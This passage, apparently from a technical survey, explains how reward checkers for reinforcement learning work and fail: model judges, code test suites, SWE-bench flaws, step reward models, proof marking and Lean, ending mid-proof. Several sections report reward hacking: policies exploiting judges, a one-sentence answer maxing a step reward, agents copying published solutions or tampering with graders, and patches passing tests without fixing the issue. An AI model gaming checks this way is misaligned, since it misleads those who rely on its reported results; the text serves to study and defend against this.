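A model judge can recognise equivalent answers that no written rule covers. Its prompt contains the key and the extracted answer, usually with the question, and instructs it to decide whether the two answers are equivalent. This is a much narrower task than a preference judgement, since the judge does not have to solve the problem. Huang and colleagues left the question out when they used small general-purpose models, to stop them overthinking the comparison, but the judge then lacks information such as whether the answer should be a percentage.

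Chen and colleagues trained a family of judges, called xVerify, on labelled responses from 15 models. An xVerify model reads the whole response, so it can extract the final answer as well as compare it with the key. On mathematics questions, the versions they highlight agreed with the human-checked labels 94.6% to 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify. GPT-4o with a plain prompt agreed 95.8% of the time, but using it to judge the full test set of about 6,000 responses cost $13.09. That is cheap for an evaluation but not for training, which may need millions of verdicts.

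Model judges can also make a more harmful kind of error than rule-based checkers do. Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues found on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Suppose each checks 1,000 responses, of which 400 are correct.

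| | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 400 | 358 | 335 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 600 | 0 | 202 |
| Total accepted | 358 | 537 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 100% | 62% |

The judge accepts 50% more answers than the rule but fewer correct ones. On an easier set, where 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, the judge's precision would be 91%.

Other judges do much better. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters had a precision of about 0.98 or higher on all four mathematics sets when Huang and colleagues used it alone. A developer has to test the specific judge and prompt on responses like those the judge will grade. The test should include some responses with no content, because a judge can mark these correct.

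### Consulting a model only after the rule rejects

Rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so a hybrid checker accepts those answers without further checks and sends only the rejected ones to a model, which also reduces compute. The hybrid checker cannot catch the rules' false positives, such as accepting 10,001 when the key is 10,000, because those answers never reach the model.

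In a hybrid, the model judge still has to grade every wrong answer that the rule rejects. In the example of 1,000 responses, the rule rejects 42 correct answers and all 600 wrong ones. If the judge keeps the same error rates on these, it recovers 35 of the correct answers but accepts 202 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 100% to 66%. To keep that share at 99%, the hybrid would need a judge that accepts only about four of the 600 wrong answers, a false positive rate of less than 0.7%.

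Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. On one of their mathematics sets, the small model alone had a recall of 0.77, partly because it generated too much reasoning on easy cases. The hybrid raised recall from Math-Verify's 0.935 to 0.968 but lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986. For every 1,000 correct answers in the set, it accepted 33 more correct answers and about nine more wrong ones than Math-Verify alone. A policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% across six mathematics benchmarks, 2.3 points above a policy trained with Math-Verify alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

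Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a judge that works the same way but adds only 6% to training time. It also has 1.5 billion parameters, but it outputs "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. A version that wrote out its reasoning first gave similar results, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19. The researchers trained TinyV on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. Some were real responses that the rule had rejected, and others were correct answers that a language model had rewritten in unusual forms.

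The benefit comes partly from problems the policy rarely solves. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Early in one training run, the rule marked every answer wrong in 50% of groups, but language models that rechecked the answers found none correct in only 35%. In the other 15% of groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no reward.

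With TinyV, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for one starting model and by 2.8 for another. Most of this gain came from a single benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had assembled from questions whose correct answers the rule-based checker tends to reject. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. Those three may understate the benefit, because the rule-based checker graded them and could reject correct answers in unusual forms. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's false positive rate.

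### Why a much more accurate checker may add little

xVerify is correct about 97% of the time across all the question types in its test set, compared with 66% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify's advantage was only 0.8 points when the two served as training rewards.

Part of the explanation is that the 66% includes questions that Math-Verify was not designed for. It scored 54% on multiple-choice questions and 30% on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. On mathematics the gap is about ten points, and most of the errors there that a better checker could fix are probably false negatives. A rule that misses one correct answer in ten still rewards the other nine, so the policy can usually learn which answers are right.

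The policy also adapts to its checker. Gupta and Joshi note that policies trained against Math-Verify learn to put their answers in a box, because boxed answers pass. After that, a checker that can find unboxed answers helps less. But a policy can adapt only so far, because it can't turn every answer into a plain number. On questions that Xu and colleagues chose for their difficulty, false negatives remained a problem throughout training.

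A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses also does not show how well it will work in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model from their hybrid, which made it more accurate on labelled responses. But its advantage over the rule in training shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6, because the policy learned to exploit it and training eventually collapsed.

A better checker helps more when rule-based checking misses more correct answers. In general science, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, Huang and colleagues added a different trained judge and raised the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. For short numerical answers, fixing the normaliser takes fewer resources and may help nearly as much.

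### Tests to run before trusting a checker

Most of these tests need no human labels, and they can run on an ordinary processor if the checker is rule-based.

1. Check every key against itself. This sounds too easy to be useful, but Xin cites a report that one standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own keys. A question whose key fails this test will probably never produce a reward for the standard answer.

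2. Rewrite each key without changing its value. Add a full stop, a space and a line break, swap `\frac` for `\dfrac`, turn fractions into exact decimals, and reorder the elements of sets. Count the rejections separately for each kind of rewrite, because one faulty rule may cause most of them.

3. Change each key so that it is wrong. Add one, reverse the sign, or swap the ends of an interval. Use keys of very different sizes and report the results by size, since an average can hide a fault like the one that begins at 10,000.

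4. Count crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers separately from rejections. A checker that crashes on every set would otherwise appear to reject every wrong set correctly.

5. Have people label a sample of the policy's real responses, including some that the checker rejected. Rewritten keys can't show how often each kind of error occurs in practice. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own output at the start of training and again at the end, because the answers change as the policy learns.

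6. Record the checker's name, version and extraction settings, and the versions of the software it depends on. Xin had to fix the version of the library that Math-Verify uses to read LaTeX, because different versions behave differently. A routine software update can therefore change a model's score, so the developer should rerun the tests after each one.

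## Running code against tests

Many programs can do the same job, so a programming task can't be graded against a single stored answer. Developers instead run the program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the expected ones. Each input and its expected result form a test, and the tests for one task make up a test suite. A program that passes has been checked only on the inputs in the suite.

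### From a task to a reward

The developer first specifies what the program should do. One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, is to write a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without repeats. The description should also define the permitted inputs, including whether a list may be empty. Otherwise, a program can fail a test because it rests on a different but reasonable assumption.

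One test for this task gives the function the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] and expects [2, 3]. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe a ChatGPT function that passed all of the task's original tests but was still wrong. Its last line converted the sorted list to a set, a Python data type that does not keep its elements in order. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order anyway, but the function failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

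The grader then runs the program in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and limits its time and memory so that an endless loop can't hold up training. Correct programs can fail if these limits are badly set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found graders that ran every test in a large code base when only a few counted. Restricting 253 tasks to the relevant tests removed time-outs and out-of-memory failures.

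Finally, the developer turns the results into a reward. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead gives the policy something to learn from when no program is fully correct, but it also rewards programs that have solved nothing. For example, if a function must decide whether a number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, a program that always answers "no" passes about 83% of random tests, because only 168 of these numbers are prime.

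Suppose that one program in a GRPO group of eight is correct, three always answer "no" and four crash. The two rewards give these advantages:

| Program | All-or-nothing | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +1.28 |
| Always "no" | −0.38 | +0.90 |
| Crashes | −0.38 | −0.99 |

When the reward is the share of tests passed, training makes a useless program more probable if it passes some of the tests. An all-or-nothing reward avoids this, but the policy then learns nothing from a task until it has fully solved it at least once.

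### Fixed tests and random inputs

A developer who writes tests by hand can aim them at likely mistakes but has to work out every expected output, so handwritten test suites tend to be short. If the developer has a reference program known to be correct, a computer can generate inputs and compare its outputs with those of the program being tested. This is called differential testing.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which extends existing test suites. For each HumanEval task, they gave ChatGPT the reference program and had it generate about 30 inputs. A simple program then altered these inputs, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote conditions, such as "n must be positive", to discard invalid inputs.

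Comparing outputs directly works only if each input has one correct output. If a task accepts any shortest route through a maze, the grader needs a separate program to check that a route is valid and as short as possible. In differential testing, mistakes in the reference program can also cause grading errors. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs. One was meant to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets, so a correct program would have given a different answer. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference programs before using them.

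### How many tests are enough

If a program is wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A program that is wrong on 2% of inputs passes 50 random tests about 36% of the time, since 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. It passes 500 about 0.004% of the time. Random testing is therefore very good at finding common errors.

Rare errors are much harder to find this way. Suppose a function checks whether a date exists, and the tests draw a day from 1 to 31, a month from 1 to 12 and a year from 1900 to 1999. A program that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year fails on only one of the 37,200 possible inputs, 29 February 1900.

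| Random tests | Chance of passing if wrong on 2% of inputs | Chance of passing if wrong on 1 input in 37,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 98.7% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 87% |

A 95% chance of catching the leap-year error would take about 111,000 random tests, three times the number of possible inputs. Someone who knows the calendar rule can catch it with one test. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Inputs made by altering a few starting examples resemble one another, so a thousand of them may find fewer errors than the formula predicts. A formal proof can cover every input, but it requires a mathematically exact specification.

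A small suite of well-chosen tests can catch nearly as many wrong programs as a larger one. Liu and colleagues cut their enlarged suite to about 16 tests per task, mainly by keeping tests that had caught other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this short suite and 76.2% on the full one. The researchers also tried choosing the additional tests only to exercise every branch of the code, which is how programmers often judge a suite. That took about 11 tests per task, but GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so most of the wrong programs that the full suite caught now passed.

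### What longer suites found

EvalPlus raised HumanEval's average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and some models changed rank. Phind-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT by 71.3% to 73.2% on the original tests but led by 67.1% to 63.4% on the longer suite. Weak tests had therefore inflated some models' scores more than others'. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models revise code over several turns, still uses the longer suites for grading.

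EvalPlus also covers MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and raises the average number of tests per task from three to 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning on these tasks and found that the extra tests rejected 15.3% of the programs that the original tests accepted. Some of the rejected programs may have been correct, because the extra tests also have faults.

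### Tests for changes to real software

SWE-bench uses larger tasks. A model receives the code of a public software project and an issue (a bug report or feature request), and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader runs the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. The patch must make the tests that failed on the old code pass, without breaking those that already passed. The model does not see these tests.

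The developers wrote the tests for one fix, so the tests may reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example in which the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. These flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined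 the other 362 tasks. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in 9.4% of all tasks human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common problem. Dan and colleagues released a corrected version in October after repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642, so even the corrected version no longer separates the strongest models.

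### How many suites accept a wrong patch

An auditor can look for weak test suites by asking a model to write a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The first version of the audit reported that 28.6% of these tasks accepted a wrong patch, as did at least 25% of tasks in the R2E-Gym training set. Papers such as the survey by Gupta and Joshi still cite these figures, usually as 25% to 28.5%.

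Rajan has since lowered the first figure to 22.4%, because for three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only passing patches were essentially the real fix. The revised audit runs each passing patch and the real fix on 6 to 12 further inputs and counts the task only if the two give different results. For R2E-Gym, the revised count is two to four tasks out of 16.

The rate also depends heavily on the model that writes the patches. The last column below counts only differences on a case that the issue describes.

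| Model writing the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the real fix | Differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch that behaves differently from the real fix may still be valid, so the middle column probably overstates the number of wrong patches. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

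These rates apply when a model tries to fool the tests. Rajan also examined patches by agents (models that work through a task by running commands) that had only been asked to solve tasks. All the patches had passed their tests, and developers had used them as training data. Wrong fixes made up 6.9% of 873 patches in one collection, 5.4% of 485 in a second and 2.3% of 384 in a third. Models made the final judgement in every case, with no human labels.

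### Training on a leaky suite

Wrong programs that pass the tests inflate a benchmark score, but it is less obvious that rewarding them produces a worse model. Zhang tested this in July 2026 with a preregistered experiment, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before there were any results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with two different rewards. One was based on the original MBPP tests, about three per task, and the other on only the extra EvalPlus tests, about 105 per task. Both versions used GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with eight programs per group, and Zhang repeated each with five random seeds. The trained models then attempted 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and Zhang graded all of their programs with the extra tests.

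Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead on the held-out tasks. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would be acceptably small, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75. Both versions had improved on the starting model by about two points, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap.

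Part of the explanation is that many rewarded programs were wrongly counted as errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The 47.6% estimate was not part of the preregistered comparison, and it fell from 68.8% as the rules for excluding faulty tests improved.

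The policy also did not learn to produce more of these programs, which made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, and the weak tests did not catch them. When a group contains both correct and wrong programs that pass, GRPO reinforces them equally, so it does not push the policy toward the wrong ones. The exception is a group in which every accepted program is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

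Two other small models gave similar results, with average held-out gaps below the 1.5-point limit. Zhang also trained both models for 800 steps and found no rise in false positives, although the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

The experiment shows that training reward can overstate what a model has learned, but not that weak tests are harmless. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, and five seeds were too few to reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1.5 points. An average can also hide damage on particular tasks. On held-out tasks whose original test suites were leaky, the models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse, but Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the effect was reversed in one of the other models. A larger model that can discover how to trigger false positives may behave very differently,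 as such models have in other training runs.

The experiment also shows a way to find weak test suites before training that takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the answers rewarded during training were false positives, as judged by the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of all false positives.

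### When the tests reject correct programs

A later experiment suggests that false negatives may be the more urgent problem on larger tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Yikai Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two models looked for requirements that the tests enforced but the issue did not state, then wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue. An error was counted only if the tests rejected this fix. By this measure, the tests for 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged could reject a correct patch.

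The errors were concentrated in tasks that seemed hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a model with 9 billion parameters never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop tasks that are never solved, but this did not improve the trained model, because a model learns almost nothing from them under GRPO. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do affect training, because they reward patches that happen to match a detail nobody asked for.

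Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Adding tests to catch false positives brought no detectable further gain, even though 26.1% of the distinct passing patches in the audited set were wrong. But the new tests caught only about a quarter of those patches, so most wrong patches could still earn a reward. Removing nearly all of them might still help.

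### Repairing a suite

A test suite that accepts wrong programs needs more tests. A model can write them quickly, but many will be faulty. Rajan asked a model for tests that would reject wrong patches, then ran each test on the real fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the real fix. Some used a wrong import path, and others checked for the opposite of what the documentation described. Adding such tests would replace false positives with false negatives, because the suite would then reject correct programs.

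A model judge could not reliably identify good tests. Of its verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, Rajan could check 61 by running the code, and only 31 of those were right. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

A new test should pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong program it targets. Using this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. A test can meet both conditions and still reject a different correct solution, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message. Running the test on several independently written correct solutions helps catch this.

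If the existing tests enforce a requirement that the task doesn't mention, the developer can add it to the description. Dan and colleagues had engineers do this without revealing how the reference solution worked. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, then wrote a solution from the new description, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. Zhang and colleagues automated a similar process, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. One successful repair added a single sentence and raised a model's success on the task from none of eight attempts to seven.

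### Separating the grader from the agent

Coding agents can edit files, install software and run commands. If the grader runs in the same environment, an agent may alter something the grader relies on and receive a passing grade for code that does not work. Telling the agent not to touch the tests is weak protection, and it does not cover the other software the grader uses.

The remedy is to grade the work in an environment the agent has never had access to. Dan and colleagues apply only the agent's patch to an untouched copy of the project in a new container, restore the original test files and run the grader there. Changes outside the patch therefore don't affect the grade. Some solutions that passed in the agent's environment failed in the fresh copy. A patch can still contain something deceptive, so they also inspect the patches.

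The agent should not be able to look up the answer either. With internet access, one leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of these when it could no longer reach the site with the solutions. Dan and colleagues therefore block all network access except to the model itself while the agent works, and remove the real fix from the project's stored history.

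Even a fully isolated grader can still pass a wrong patch if its tests miss the error. After these repairs, Rajan sampled 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and, for 23 of them, found a wrong patch that passed the tests. One patch was supposed to add a security option that blocked untrusted arguments, but it blocked only the two arguments that appeared in the tests.

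## Checking reasoning steps and proofs

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong working. Take this problem: "A class has 24 pupils. A quarter of them are absent, and the rest form groups of three. How many groups are there?" The key is 6, and a model writes:

1. A quarter of 24 is 8, so 8 pupils are absent.
2. 24 − 8 = 18, so 18 pupils are present.
3. 18 ÷ 3 = 6, so there are 6 groups.

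The first two steps are wrong, since a quarter of 24 is 6 and 24 − 8 is 16. The mistakes cancel, so a final-answer checker matches the 6 with the key and accepts the solution. GRPO then reinforces the two false steps as strongly as it would sound ones. If the question asks for a proof, there may be no final answer to compare. The alternatives to checking the final answer are to score each step, to have a person or a model mark the whole argument, or to write the argument in a language that a computer can check.

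### Labelling the steps

A process reward model, or step reward model, scores each step of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels, but sound reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best method reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

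A step reward model needs examples of good and bad steps, and the most direct way to get them is to have people label steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels, released as PRM800K. Labellers marked each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The model trained on these labels picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Human labels are expensive and still contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

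*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the labellers with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step gets a good label if the continuations reach the right final answer. In the example above, few continuations of step 1 would reach 6, because 16 pupils do not divide into groups of three. Step 1 rightly gets a bad label. But nearly every continuation of step 2 would reach 6, so step 2 gets a good label even though 24 − 8 is not 18. Sampling measures whether a step is likely to lead to the right answer, which is different from whether the step is true.

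A third method has a model judge look for the first mistake. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined this with sampling and kept only the solutions where both methods found the first mistake in the same place. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the resulting labels, and several experiments below use this model.

### Turning step scores into one reward

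GRPO normally needs one reward per solution, so the developer has to combine the step scores. The right rule depends on what the scores mean. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last score for Skywork, a reward model whose scores estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, and the lowest score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which looks for the first wrong step. Other developers multiply the scores. The table applies each rule to three invented solutions.

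| Solution | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, the third one wrong | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Twenty sound steps | 0.97 each | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| One sentence with no mathematics in it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last score can hide an earlier mistake, and the product penalises long solutions even when every step is sound. An empty solution gets the highest score under all three rules because it contains nothing that could be wrong.

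### What policies learn from step scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using scores for its reasoning steps as the only reward. When the scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

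With the smaller Skywork model as the reward, the policy wrote long, elaborate solutions instead. Reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
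|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training added 0.395 to the reward, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The drop is probably not just an effect of rewording, which lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 in a test with a larger Skywork model. But the 43% comes from one reward model and one policy. The other 57% doesn't reflect better mathematics either, because hardly any of the policy's solutions to the training problems were right. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so it had few correct solutions to learn from and could gain reward more easily in other ways.

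A simpler test shows that these scores can depend little on the problem. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the solution, the average score fell by 0.07 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and by 0.20 for the larger Skywork model.

A model that resisted one kind of attack could still be fooled during training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and mostly found formatting marks and connecting words such as "therefore". On eight solutions not used in the search, these tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose score fell slightly, although the policy fooled that model completely with one sentence.

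In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) compared step scores with a final-answer checker as the training reward by separately training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The copy rewarded for correct answers scored 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while the copy rewarded with the product of its step scores got 31.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 92.3% and 92.0%. Model size may not explain the smaller gap, because the larger model's training changed only a small set of added weights and allowed solutions four times as long.

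Step scores are most useful when the answer checker gives the policy nothing to learn from. After one pass through the training problems, the smaller model still failed every attempt on 39.9% of them. Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the step reward model only when all attempts at a problem fail, and otherwise uses the answer checker alone. It gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The algorithm then compares these sums across the attempts at the same problem. A habit that raises every sum by the same amount is therefore not rewarded, although one that appears in only some of the solutions still can be.

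VeriGate raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one set of competition problems. Most of the benefit probably comes from the restriction to failed groups, since GSM8K accuracy returned to 71.0% when Agrawal and colleagues applied the same restriction to the product of step scores.

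They also scored the trained policies with another step reward model that was not used in training. The policy trained on products averaged 0.51 from its own reward model and 0.03 from the other one. VeriGate's averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison, so the high score of 0.51 was specific to one reward model and did not indicate correct answers. A second model is therefore useful for detecting such misleading scores when no answer key is available.

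### Marking written proofs

Marking a whole proof can reveal flaws that step scores miss, such as a case that the argument never considers. In mathematical olympiads, people mark each proof out of seven points against a marking scheme. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model earned less than 5%, although such models already did well in competitions that ask only for a number. Models that marked the same proofs were far too generous, inflating some scores by a factor of up to 20.

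Better instructions close much of the gap between model and expert marking. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues gave a model a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined several of its marking attempts. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points out of seven, which is accurate enough to pick out good proofs. When the model chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for proofs the experts chose themselves and 2.48 for those chosen by a simple marker that answered only "right" or "wrong".

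Agreement can look closer than this when a study averages marks before comparing them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared the average marks that people and an automatic marker gave each of 14 models. The correlation was 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. This supports using the marker to rank models, but it is weaker evidence for using it as a training reward. Marks that are too high on one proof and too low on another cancel in an average, whereas GRPO uses each individual mark.

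*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used a grader model to supply the reward for writing proofs. DeepSeek first trained the grader to give a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had small gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The grader was rewarded for how closely its grades matched those of experts, so it could earn reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 while describing a flaw that was not there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real, and included its score in the grader's reward. The second model's average score for the grader's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. A proof-writing model trained with the grader solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

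The loophole is common among model judges. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons 19 models gave for their preference judgements with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one comparison of advertisements with a 100-character limit, o3 found the adverts that were too long. O3-mini reached the same verdict because the better set was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji.

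Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Wang and colleagues then trained a judge whose reward was a score for its reasons if its verdict was right, and zero if the verdict was wrong. Agreement with the experts' reasons rose to 37%, compared with 25% when only the verdict counted. The experiment covered preferences in conversation, code and science, not proof marking, but it suggests that a developer who pays experts to mark proofs should also ask them to write down the flaws they found.

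### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes an exact statement of the theorem and then a proof. Here is a complete proof in Lean 4, the current version, of the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even.

```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ k : ℤ, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ k : ℤ, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k : ℤ, a + b = 2 * k := by
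  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers and ∃ means "there exists". The lines `ha` and `hb` are the hypotheses that *a* and *b* are each twice some integer. The next line is the conclusion that *a* + *b* is also twice some integer. Everything after `by` is the proof. In it, *m* and *n* name the two integers from the hypotheses, *m* + *n* is the integer required for the conclusion, and `omega`, a built-in procedure, handles the arithmetic.

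Lean turns these instructions into a long series of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic. If the kernel is sound, it rejects any invalid inference, so a mistake in `omega` or in a proof that a language model wrote will not cause Lean to accept an invalid proof. No grader has to follow the argument, and the proof's style does not affect the result.

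A program that runs Lean can still accept something that the kernel never checked. Lean accepts a claim without proof if it is marked with `sorry`, a temporary placeholder, or declared as an axiom. The `native_decide` command relies on compiled code, so a compiler bug can make Lean accept a false theorem. Before version 4.20.0, an error in the `apply?` command could also make Lean report success for a theorem that had not reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman found at least three such results among the published successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026).

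The paper recommends using an up-to-date version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof, and running comparator, a separate program that allows only a conservative set of axioms. These precautions matter even more in training, because a policy that finds a loophole in the checks will use it again.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the proof against the statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what the author meant. The next theorem differs from the first in its name, its proof and one symbol in each hypothesis, which is now ∀ ("for every") instead of ∃ ("there exists").

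```lean
theorem sum_even_wrong (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∀ k : ℤ, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∀ k : ℤ, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k : ℤ, a + b = 2 * k := by
  have h0 := ha 0
  have h1 := ha 1
  exfalso
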